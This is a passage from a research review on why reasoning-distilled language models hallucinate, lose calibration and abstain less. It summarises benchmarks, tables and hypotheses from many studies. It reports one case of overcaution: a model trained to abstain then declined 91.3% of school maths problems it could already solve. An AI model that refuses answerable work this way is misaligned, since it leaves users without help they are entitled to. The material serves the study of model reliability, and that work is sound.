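Lower accuracy and a greater readiness to answer seem to spread to other questions differently. In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either known or unknown facts and then measured its accuracy. By the end of training, the model trained on unknown facts was 13.7 points less accurate than the one trained on known facts on similar questions, and about 8 points less accurate on somewhat different ones. The gap was only 0.4 points on MMLU, whose questions are much less similar.

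The gap also depended on the prompt. When Gong and colleagues added worked examples with a few steps of reasoning, the gap shrank from 13.7 points to about 3 on the similar questions. Reasoning may therefore help a distilled student recover facts that it still stores. But these tests measured accuracy and did not show whether the models had become less likely to abstain.

There is evidence that training can affect abstention on questions far from the training material. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer earned one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned none. They then told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know, and tested them on questions with no answer. Some were mathematics problems with missing information,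 and others were factual questions such as where all aliens are located.

After training, all four models refused both factual and mathematical questions less often. Three refused fewer than 10% of the factual questions, and the fourth refused 16%. The training involved no solutions written by a teacher and no unfamiliar facts about people or places, so mathematics training alone can make a model more willing to answer factual questions. This matters because most public collections of reasoning traces consist largely of mathematics.

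When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing them, refusals on the factual questions rose to between 70% and 99% in the three larger models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached only 35% and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems before it refused reliably. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but this is not certain because all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical. A model that refused almost any factual question would have scored just as well.

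Wei and colleagues found that training can also make a model decline questions it is able to answer. After supervised training taught a model to say "I don't know" to factual questions it could not answer, it declined 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems. It had solved 83% of them before that training.

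## Factual errors and calibration measured in released distilled models

DeepSeek published no factual recall scores for its students, but it released the models, so other researchers could test them. Yao and colleagues did so in May 2025. They put the questions in SimpleQA and TriviaQA to twelve reasoning models and to a non-reasoning counterpart of each, and had another model, Qwen3-32B, grade the answers. Five of the twelve were distilled. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by these five and by the models they started from:

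| Starting model | SimpleQA, before | SimpleQA, after | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 | 7.4 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 | 16.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 | 5.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 |

DeepSeek trained the first four models as students, and Alibaba trained the last to make Qwen3-14B. Accuracy fell in seven of the ten comparisons. The student based on Llama-3.1-8B lost almost half its score on SimpleQA and a quarter of its score on TriviaQA. The others lost much less, and Qwen2.5-14B's rise from 5.1% to 5.2% is about four questions. This fits the idea that distillation harms small students most, but only one of the five had fewer than 14 billion parameters.

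When a student's score on TriviaQA drops by 16 points, it is failing questions that its starting model could answer. It has lost knowledge, or the ability to recall it, as in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, but the drop does not show that it asserts things it never knew. Although the grader could mark an answer as "not attempted", Yao and colleagues report only the share of correct answers. The remaining 52.8% for the smallest student could include refusals and unfinished answers as well as false claims.

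### The contrast with reinforcement learning

Four other models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and two GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI) had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. All four beat their counterparts, by 0.6 to 4.7 points on SimpleQA and 2.2 to 4.0 points on TriviaQA. The remaining three models in the comparison had only reinforcement learning, and they scored 5.6 to 29.9 points lower on TriviaQA than the models they started from. Yao and colleagues conclude that either kind of training alone makes a model more prone to hallucination, while the two together generally make it less so.

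That conclusion depends partly on the choice of counterparts. Qwen3-32B's counterpart was the same model with reasoning switched off, so its gain shows the effect of reasoning before answering, not the effect of training. DeepSeek-R1's counterpart was the chat version of DeepSeek-V3, because the researchers could not run the base version that R1 started from. The smaller GLM model was also compared with a model already tuned to follow instructions. Only the larger GLM model was compared with a base model, as most of the distilled students were.

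The prompts may also have put the students at a disadvantage. They included three worked examples before each question for every base model, and the same examples inside the user's message for the chat and reasoning models. Base models need such examples to answer in the right form. DeepSeek's paper advises against them for R1 because they consistently lowered its performance, and its students may have inherited this weakness.

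According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its smaller models, including Qwen3-14B, first on text from larger models and then by on-policy distillation. DeepSeek's four students are therefore the only models in the comparison that learned solely through supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text.

Later studies have reached different conclusions about whether reinforcement learning helps. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that it improved recall of stored facts more than supervised fine-tuning on correct reasoning traces did. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, exact matches with the reference answer rose from 7.5% to 17.0%. A second measure of recall rose only from 25.5% to 27.6%, so much of the gain may have come from better-formatted answers. However, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of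 Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Li and Ng's finding that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after supervised fine-tuning.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, point out that the twelve pairs differ in data, rewards and training method all at once. None of the 58 sources they reviewed shows that one specified change, with everything else held constant, both improves a model's reasoning and makes it less reliable on facts. This gap reflects how researchers have designed their studies, and the harm may still be real. Yao and colleagues themselves call for stricter experiments, which they lacked the resources to run.

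### Loops, mismatched answers and changes to the weights

Yao and colleagues also looked for two faults in the wrong answers. One is looping, in which a model repeats the same flawed reasoning until it reaches its length limit without giving an answer. The other is a mismatch between the trace and the final answer, as in the Red Hot Peppers example.

| Model | Loops, SimpleQA | Loops, TriviaQA | Mismatches, SimpleQA | Mismatches, TriviaQA |
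|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only, 7 billion | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Both kinds of training, 32 billion | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The percentages are shares of each model's wrong answers. Mismatches were rare in the distilled model, so the Red Hot Peppers example is an unusual error. Loops were common, but they are not hallucinations in the sense used here, because a model that never answers makes no false claim to the user. They could still explain a good part of the lost accuracy. If loops made up the same share of wrong answers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama student as for the 7-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA (17.9%), they would account for about 9 points of its 52.8% error rate. Its accuracy fell by 16 points, and the non-reasoning models that the researchers checked never looped.

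The researchers measured how far the average weight moved in training to see whether larger changes lead to more factual errors. The larger GLM model's weights moved about three times as far as those of DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student and seven times as far as Qwen3-14B's, yet its accuracy rose on both tests. So the size of the change can't explain the errors by itself. But an average over billions of weights doesn't show which ones changed, and a small change in the layers that store facts could matter more than a large one elsewhere.

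### Confidence measured by repeated sampling

Yao and colleagues used repeated sampling to measure calibration on TriviaQA for three kinds of training. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student had an expected calibration error of 0.127, 0.015 higher than its starting model's. The error rose by 0.073 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B and fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for the larger GLM model.

The larger of the two increases was in the model that also had on-policy distillation. Calibration barely worsened in the one student trained only on its teacher's text. This is roughly what the theory of imitation predicts, since a perfect imitator can be well calibrated and still state its guesses as facts.

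The same paper claims that distillation also erases the model's internal information about uncertainty. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. But nine of the ten published probe scores are identical to the same models' accuracies on TriviaQA. The Llama student, for example, has 47.2% for both. One model trained by reinforcement learning has a probe score of 15.5%, although a probe that always predicted a wrong answer would have scored 84.5%. The probe scores look like a copying error and are not evidence that the information is gone.

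*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It trained probes on reasoning models at the point where the trace ends and the answer begins. The probes' estimates were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, including on tests that the probes had not been trained on. Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.178 on familiar kinds of question and 0.542 on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the model on the probe's estimates reduced these errors to 0.024 and 0.113. So a distilled model can still have a usable signal of what it does not know, even though it does not express that signal by default.

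### The same student looks both well and badly calibrated

Two other groups asked models to state their confidence. They reached opposite conclusions about DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B, which both compared with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the student was better calibrated than the instruct model. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the two were about equally accurate, but the student's calibration error was 0.042 and the instruct model's was 0.129. The instruct model gave a confidence of about 85% or 95% for more than four fifths of its answers, while the student used a wider range. Across six reasoning models and six tests, the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 cases. Calibration improved gradually over the course of the traces, and it got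 worse when the researchers removed the parts where the model considered alternatives or went back over its steps.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the student was better calibrated than the instruct model on mathematics and science but worse on factual questions. On SimpleQA, the student's calibration error was 0.702, against 0.623 for the instruct model. For the 14-billion-parameter versions, the errors were 0.719 and 0.625.

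The difficulty of the questions can explain most of this disagreement. The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can't exceed its calibration error, and it equals that error if the model is overconfident throughout. From the published figures, one can therefore estimate how sure the student with 32 billion parameters said it was on each test:

| Test | Source | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average stated confidence |
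|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yoon and colleagues | 73% | 0.042 | 69–77% |
| NonambigQA | Yoon and colleagues | 49% | 0.195 | About 69% |
| FreshQA | Zeng and colleagues | 36% | 0.483 | About 85% |
| SimpleQA | Zeng and colleagues | 7% | 0.702 | About 78% |

The last three estimates assume that the student was overconfident at every level of confidence, which is very likely when it is wrong so often. Its accuracy was 65 points lower on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA, but its stated confidence was almost the same. A model that says it is about 75% sure of everything looks well calibrated on a test where it gets 73% right. Yoon and colleagues note that the student rarely gave a confidence below 55%. They also had it reason about its confidence before giving a number, which may have lowered the figures on their two tests.

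Distillation does not explain all of this, because the instruct model was badly overconfident on SimpleQA too. Zeng and colleagues also measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 0.5. On SimpleQA, the instruct model scored 0.615 and the student 0.611, so neither model's stated confidence was much help in identifying its correct answers about obscure facts.

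The comparison of calibration errors is also slightly unfair to the student. Zeng and colleagues computed each model's error only on the questions it attempted, and the instruct model declined far more questions than the student. If it declined the hardest ones, the questions it answered were easier than those the student answered.

### Counting abstentions

The counts of declined questions are more relevant to the argument than the calibration errors. Each model could decline a question in SimpleQA or in FreshQA, a smaller test about current and changing facts. These are the numbers that Zeng and colleagues found for both tests together:

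| Model family | Without reasoning training | Distilled | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

The distilled model with 32 billion parameters declined about 2,400 fewer questions than the instruct model, but its accuracy was only one or two points higher on each test, so it gave more than 2,000 additional wrong answers. With 14 billion parameters, the distilled model declined roughly 1,000 fewer questions than the instruct model and was slightly less accurate, so it answered nearly all of those questions wrongly. Other developers trained the same distilled models further with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, but this did not restore the abstentions.

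On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 81 questions, and its two students declined 102 and 76. We would expect similar counts if the students had learned to imitate their teacher's willingness to answer. R1 got 29.7% of the questions right, while the students got 5.7% and 7.3%, so a similar willingness to answer led the students to make far more false claims. But the similarity may have a simpler cause than imitation, since models with no teacher can also end up answering nearly every question.

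DeepSeek started from the base versions of Qwen2.5, not the instruct models in this table. The instruct models may have learned to decline questions during Alibaba's instruction training, which DeepSeek's students never received. The counts therefore show that distillation produced models much less likely to abstain than Alibaba's training did, but not that distillation made the students abstain less than they had before.

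### Students compared with their own parents

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, provides a better test of whether distillation removes abstentions, because it compares two distilled models with the instruction-tuned models they were trained from. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some lack necessary information, such as a question about how much medicine to give a dog that doesn't state the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows yet, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics.

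One student was DeepSeek's largest, which started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The other was s1.1, which started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and learned from only 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces. Abstention recall is the share of these unanswerable questions on which the model properly held back:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
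| DeepSeek's student | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 percentage points in one pair of models and by 28 in the other. The often-quoted finding that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% is the average of these two falls, as Ravikumar (2026) also observes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. The drop is therefore 24 percentage points, measured on two pairs of models.

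Still, this result is some of the best evidence that the habit of answering carries over to questions outside the training data. A thousand traces can't teach a model many new facts, but abstention fell sharply after training on them. For comparison, Kirichenko and colleagues tested the open Tülu 3 models after each stage of training. The final stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lowered abstention recall by only about two points at 8 billion parameters and one point at 70 billion.

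Part of the drop for s1.1 may come from how the researchers ran it. They capped each trace at 4,000 tokens and then added the words "Final Answer:", a cue to answer rather than refuse. The instruct models did not get this cue. The grader was a small Llama model that matched human labels 88% of the time, so a difference in style between the two kinds of model could also have affected the scores.

The traces often included doubts that were missing from the final answers. When Kirichenko and colleagues also gave the grader the traces, abstention recall rose, but the grader found more abstentions on questions that the model should have answered. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to state it. A system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention in reasoning and ordinary models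 without making them decline many more answerable questions.

Unanswerable questions differ from obscure ones, however, because more knowledge would not help a model answer them. No model can know the weight of an unknown dog, so the gap in knowledge between teacher and student does not matter there. *HalluHard* (2026) found that models were more likely to abstain on questions about invented works of art or research than on questions about real but little-known ones, and that the effect of reasoning on abstention varied across models. A student that does badly on AbstentionBench may therefore do better or worse on answerable questions when it lacks the relevant fact.

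### Students told to answer only when sure

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on obscure facts and counted wrong answers and abstentions separately. (A different group released the 1.4 million distilled examples.) They mainly wanted to know whether longer reasoning makes models more accurate. They prompted most models to answer only if sure and to say "I don't know" otherwise. For DeepSeek's students, they lengthened the reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to end.

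On 800 questions from SimpleQA, the 14-billion-parameter student's rate of wrong answers fell by more than 12 percentage points as its reasoning traces grew from about 530 tokens to 1,580. Of the questions it answered wrongly at first but not after its reasoning was extended twice, it declined 88.8% and answered the other 11.2% correctly. A model distilled only by supervised fine-tuning can therefore still decline obscure questions, at least when the prompt tells it to.

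This student was an exception, since the two other DeepSeek students showed no consistent improvement with longer reasoning. It also still gave more wrong answers than the student based on Llama-3.1-8B. But a second experiment produced a similar result. The researchers sampled 15 responses to each question and took the most common one, which lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's rate of wrong answers by more than 15 points. On 92.6% of the SimpleQA questions that it no longer got wrong, the student's most common response was "I don't know". Its first attempt at those questions had been a false claim, so a user who asks only once may get a false claim too.

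But longer reasoning can also increase factual errors. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, its rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined. In one trace, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" after inventing details that supported the date. This resembles the delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence. gpt-oss-20b is not one of the distilled students, but a student that writes long traces could make the same error.

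Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why more reasoning rarely helps with obscure facts. Let A be the correct answer to question c, M the trained model, and R the response after any amount of reasoning without outside sources. Then

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Reasoning can bring out what a model has stored, but it can't add a fact that the model lacks. For a fact that a student does not know and can't infer, the only reliable way to avoid a false claim is to abstain. The rate of false claims is the share of questions that a model answers multiplied by its error rate on those answers, and for unknown facts only the first of these can fall much.

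Alibaba's small distilled models show this clearly. Zhao and colleagues ran them on SimpleQA with reasoning switched off and on, again telling them to answer only when sure. The abstentions below are the remainder after right and wrong answers:

| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
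| Qwen3-14B | Off | 4.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 3.4% | 33.1% | 63.5% |

Qwen3-8B answered four fifths of the questions with reasoning off and a third with it on. The share of its answers that were wrong fell only from 95% to 90%, so nearly all of the improvement came from declining more often. Both models declined most of the questions they could not answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distillation leaves a small model unable to recognise what it does not know. But both also had on-policy distillation, so they are weaker evidence about students trained only on a teacher's text.

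When the researchers removed this one-sentence instruction and simply asked for the answer, the distilled model Qwen3-8B gave false answers to more than 90% of the obscure questions, up from 30%. Such differences in prompts may partly explain why these results conflict with the very low counts of abstentions from Zeng and colleagues.

Other measurements of small distilled models fall within this range. *KnowRL* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion parameters answered 78% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, and 58% after reinforcement learning that rewarded factual accuracy. *$S^3$* (2026) tested four variants of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model whose original release Alibaba also made by distillation. The variants answered 16% to 20% of the 4,326 questions correctly and 69% to 80% incorrectly. The number of questions they declined ranged from 13 to 675.

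## Other explanations for errors in distilled models

A gap in knowledge between teacher and student is only one possible reason why distilled models give so many false answers. The teacher may guess when it is unsure, and the student may copy the habit. The student may also memorise the teacher's mistakes, or long training on mathematics may make the student lose facts or recall them less reliably. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they need different remedies. For example, a more cautious teacher would reduce copied guessing but would not stop the student from losing facts.

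### Copied guessing

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers unintentionally reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday at random. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked scored answers this way.

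Developers choose training methods partly by these scores, which discourages them from fixing the problem. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

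There is good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 guesses, since it got most SimpleQA questions wrong but declined to answer very few. DeepSeek's filter for correct answers would have kept R1's lucky guesses.

A teacher that guesses increases its student's false answers by the largest proportion when the student knows nearly as much as the teacher. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the increase was slight. If the student in that example had known 80 of the teacher's 90 answers, a guessing teacher would have about doubled the student's false answers, from 9 or 10 to 19.

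Kalai and his co-authors also proved that a model can learn to make false claims from entirely true text. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern predicts. Leaving out some small corrections, it is

error rate ≥ s − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about a fifth of such questions wrong. The proof covers training on questions and answers, and the researchers mention distillation as a case of this. It assumes that the model has no other source for the facts, so it does not directly apply to a student that learned many of them in its original training. But it does show that neither a guessing teacher nor a mistaken one is necessary for a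 student to hallucinate.

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, hypothesize that student models hallucinate overconfidently because their teachers were trained by reinforcement learning. They suggest that rewards for correct answers make the teacher guess more and that distillation passes the teacher's overconfidence on to the student. Their experiment does not test this hypothesis.

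Zhan and colleagues examined failures in students of deliberately altered teachers. To make Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B hard to copy, as a company might want to do to protect its model, they gave these teachers extra training that rewarded text unlike what a much smaller model would write. The altered teachers stayed about as accurate as before, but their students became much less accurate. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 27.6%. On-policy distillation from the unaltered teacher raised it to 70.5%, so the drop is little evidence about ordinary distillation.

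Zhan and colleagues looked only at questions that the student had usually answered correctly before distillation, so its later errors on them cannot be cases of asserting something it never knew. In some cases, the student reached the right answer, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify", and changed it to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same point, it kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time.

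A better test would compare students of two teachers that know the same facts, one that guesses when unsure and one that declines to answer. The cautious teacher's student should make few false claims if copied guessing is the main cause, but still make many if the main cause is the knowledge gap. The training text would have to include the teacher's refusals, which a filter for correct answers removes.

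### Copied mistakes

Teachers are also sometimes wrong without guessing, and a student may learn their errors as facts. In on-policy distillation, these errors can enter through the teacher's corrections. Zhan and colleagues had small models write several traces for each question and checked which the teacher's probabilities favoured. On SuperGPQA, a difficult test covering many academic subjects, the unaltered Qwen3-8B favoured a wrong trace over a correct one 59.7% of the time, and the larger Qwen3-32B did so 65.6% of the time. On mathematics, the figures were between 35% and 39%. A trace's length also affects this measure, but the results suggest that a larger teacher is not necessarily a better guide on factual questions.

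In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a student model imitates a flawed teacher too closely. They trained the teacher on responses from an oracle model, which stood in for the truth, and then trained the student to imitate the teacher. Because the oracle was also a language model, they could calculate how far the student's probabilities were from the oracle's. They define teacher hacking as training that brings the student closer to the teacher but takes it further from the oracle.

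Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained on a fixed set of responses, but not when the teacher or the student generated new responses during training. More varied prompts or a larger stock of responses also helped. Stored reasoning traces are a fixed set, so one would expect teacher hacking when a student trains on a small number of them many times, as in Kopiczko and colleagues' work.

But Tiapkin and colleagues measured distances between probabilities and did not count false statements. A student can copy a teacher's mistakes without teacher hacking in their sense. Suppose it learns 80 true facts and 20 false ones from its teacher. It may well be closer to the truth overall, but it now makes 20 false claims it did not make before. Training on new responses from the teacher would not prevent this either, because a teacher that has learned a wrong date will keep giving it.

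Some evidence suggests that students do not simply memorise the errors in traces. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 16 solutions by the small model Qwen3-4B to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and 25,778 of these solutions were wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on only the wrong solutions and tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, almost as much as after training on the correct solutions (36.4%). If it had memorised the wrong answers, its accuracy should have fallen.

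This may not hold for facts, because a student cannot work out a fact again the way it can redo a sum. Wrong solutions to one problem can also contain many different errors, whereas a teacher that has stored a false fact will tend to repeat it, which makes the error easier for the student to learn.

Other results suggest that copied mistakes are at most part of the explanation. In the medical experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the student made far more errors than its teacher. On SimpleQA, R1 answered correctly 22 percentage points more often than its 32-billion-parameter student, which declined to answer fewer than 2% of the questions. On at least a fifth of the questions, therefore, the student gave a false answer and R1 gave the correct one.

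To test whether the student copies R1's errors, one could take the questions R1 answers wrongly and count how often the student gives the same wrong name. Models trained on similar web pages already share some mistakes, so one would need to subtract the rate at which the student's starting model gives that name. A clear excess would be evidence of copying. If the student mostly invents other names, the knowledge gap or copied guessing is a better explanation.

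### Lost facts

Training on long traces changes weights that may also store facts. Kaplan and colleagues showed that learning new facts can damage old ones, but the student could lose some facts even if the traces contained nothing unfamiliar. The student may also retain a fact but fail to produce it in its new style of answering. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that adapting to the task's format caused the small loss that remained after their fix.

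Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models before and after training, question by question. Average accuracy can hide forgetting, because newly correct answers cancel out lost ones. They therefore counted the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. The questions were multiple choice, so some of these changes come from lucky guesses. With k options per question, and accuracies a before training and b after it, the expected share of such changes is

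[(1 − a)/(k − 1)] × (1 − b)

With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, this is (0.2/3) × 0.3, or 2% of all questions. Harmon and colleagues subtracted it from the count and made a similar correction for questions that changed from wrong to right. The table compares two of DeepSeek's distilled models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same base models. The last two columns cover subjects such as history, law and geography.

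| Model | Forgotten, all questions | Gained, all questions | Forgotten, liberal arts | Gained, liberal arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 10.8% | 11.4% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 9.3% | 15.4% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 6.7% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 6.0% | 10.0% | 3.6% | 6.1% |

Distillation caused about as much forgetting as instruction tuning, and both students gained more correct answers than they lost. Yet in Yao and colleagues' tests, the same Llama student did much worse on TriviaQA than its starting model. Besides the loops in its reasoning, the question format may also explain the difference. A multiple-choice question displays the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it, while TriviaQA requires the model to produce it. The student may therefore still store many of the facts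 it fails to recall.

Some apparent forgetting has even simpler causes. Nemotron Code Reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on programming, seemed to forget the answers to 17.7% of the questions. But Harmon and colleagues read its responses and found that it often put its answers inside Python code, where the grading software could miss them.

The results for s1.1, the student trained on 1,000 of R1's traces, are the most useful for distinguishing forgetting from a new readiness to answer. The 32-billion-parameter version forgot the answers to only 3.9% of the questions and gained the answers to 6.2%. So little forgetting can hardly explain the large drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found in the same student.

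Forgetting was worse in smaller versions of s1.1, at 5.3% with 14 billion parameters and 7.7% with 7 billion. Either more forgetting or a wider knowledge gap could therefore explain why small students picked up more errors than large ones in the medical results.

How much a student forgets may also depend on how much probability it assigns to the traces. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters forgot more after training on reasoning from an outside model than on reasoning from a model trained by reinforcement learning. The students assigned higher probability to the second model's reasoning. The tests measured existing skills in mathematics and instruction following, not factual knowledge. Unfamiliar wording alone can make a trace improbable, so a student could forget more when trained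 on an outside model's traces even if it already knew every fact in them.

Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces may not change a model much more than reinforcement learning does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) measured how far mathematics training shifted the internal activity of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was 113.7 after supervised fine-tuning without reasoning traces, 38.2 after supervised fine-tuning with them, and 36.9 after reinforcement learning. These shifts do not show whether the model lost any facts.

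*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning first improved a model's reasoning on unfamiliar kinds of task and then made it worse, and that later reinforcement learning mostly reversed the decline. If factual recall behaves similarly, that would help explain why, in Yao and colleagues' study, most models that had both kinds of training recalled more facts than their counterparts.

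Distillation may also keep a student from learning facts it would have learned through ordinary training. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token of ordinary text. Moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall of facts, compared with ordinary training, when the student started from scratch. When the student had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved its reasoning, but the student recalled fewer facts than it did with ordinary training.

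He and colleagues' explanation is that the student had already learned the facts its teacher was sure of. The student knew 67% of the fifth of facts that the teacher predicted most confidently, but only 5% of the fifth that the teacher predicted least confidently. For the least confident fifth, distillation reinforced the correct token only about half as strongly as ordinary training did. The trade-off appeared even when the teacher was the same size as the student, so it does not require a better-informed teacher. However, the gap in recall narrowed after later training, and He and colleagues did not count false claims or abstentions.

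To distinguish lost facts from the knowledge gap, one could sort a student's new false answers by how its starting model responded to the same questions. The starting model should have answered most of those questions correctly if the student has lost facts, and declined most of them if the student has learned to answer without knowing.

### Predictions that would separate the explanations

Researchers could also change the conditions of distillation, for example by removing unfamiliar material from the traces, and see whether the false answers go away. Removing it seems practical. Yu, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on solutions to 444 problems that it had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, and it improved at mathematics about as much as it did when trained on 3,000 random problems. Researchers could test such a student on SimpleQA before and after training,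 counting abstentions, to see whether it starts to make false claims without having seen many unfamiliar facts. They would still have to check the facts in each trace, because a student can solve a problem without knowing everything its teacher's solution mentions.

Using a teacher and student of equal size is easy, but they may still know different facts, especially if different companies trained them. A copy of the student model with extra reasoning training would be a better teacher for this purpose.

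The table gives the expected number of new false answers after distillation if each explanation were the only one at work:

| Explanation | Teacher is well calibrated and declines when unsure | Traces contain no facts unknown to the student | Student is as large as the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Many | Few | Few, if both know the same facts |
| Copied guessing | Few | Few, since most guesses concern facts the student also lacks | Many |
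| Copied mistakes | Fewer, but confident mistakes remain | Few | Many, if the teacher is often wrong |
| Lost facts | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged |

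## Experiments that fit distillation to what the student knows

If a student makes false claims because its teacher knows more, fitting the training to what the student knows should reduce them. Earlier experiments did this by deleting facts the student did not know from the training text or replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". Several groups have since tried to correct the student's confidence without giving up what it can learn from a teacher.

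In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation in which the teacher and the student are the same model. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also includes help, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt.

Each response ends with a stated confidence, such as "Confidence: 0.85". Ordinary distillation treats these tokens like any others, so the student learns to copy the confidence of a model that has seen the solution.

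### What the extra information does to confidence

Here x is the question, z is the extra information, and R = 1 means the answer is correct. The student's chance of success is μ(x) = P(R = 1 | x), and the teacher's is μ_T(x, z) = P(R = 1 | x, z). A calibrated student should state a confidence of μ(x).

Zhang and colleagues prove that if z carries information about R beyond what x provides, no function of x alone can always equal μ_T(x, z). The prediction with the lowest average squared error is μ(x), and that error is E[Var(μ_T(x, z) | x)]. Suppose half of all hints raise the chance of success to 0.9 and the other half mislead the model and lower it to 0.3. A student that can't see the hint should predict 0.6, which leaves a squared error of 0.09. But 0.6 is also the student's own success rate, so this student would be perfectly calibrated.

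The bias appears when developers choose the hints. If the hints used in training never lower the expected chance of success and raise it on some questions, then

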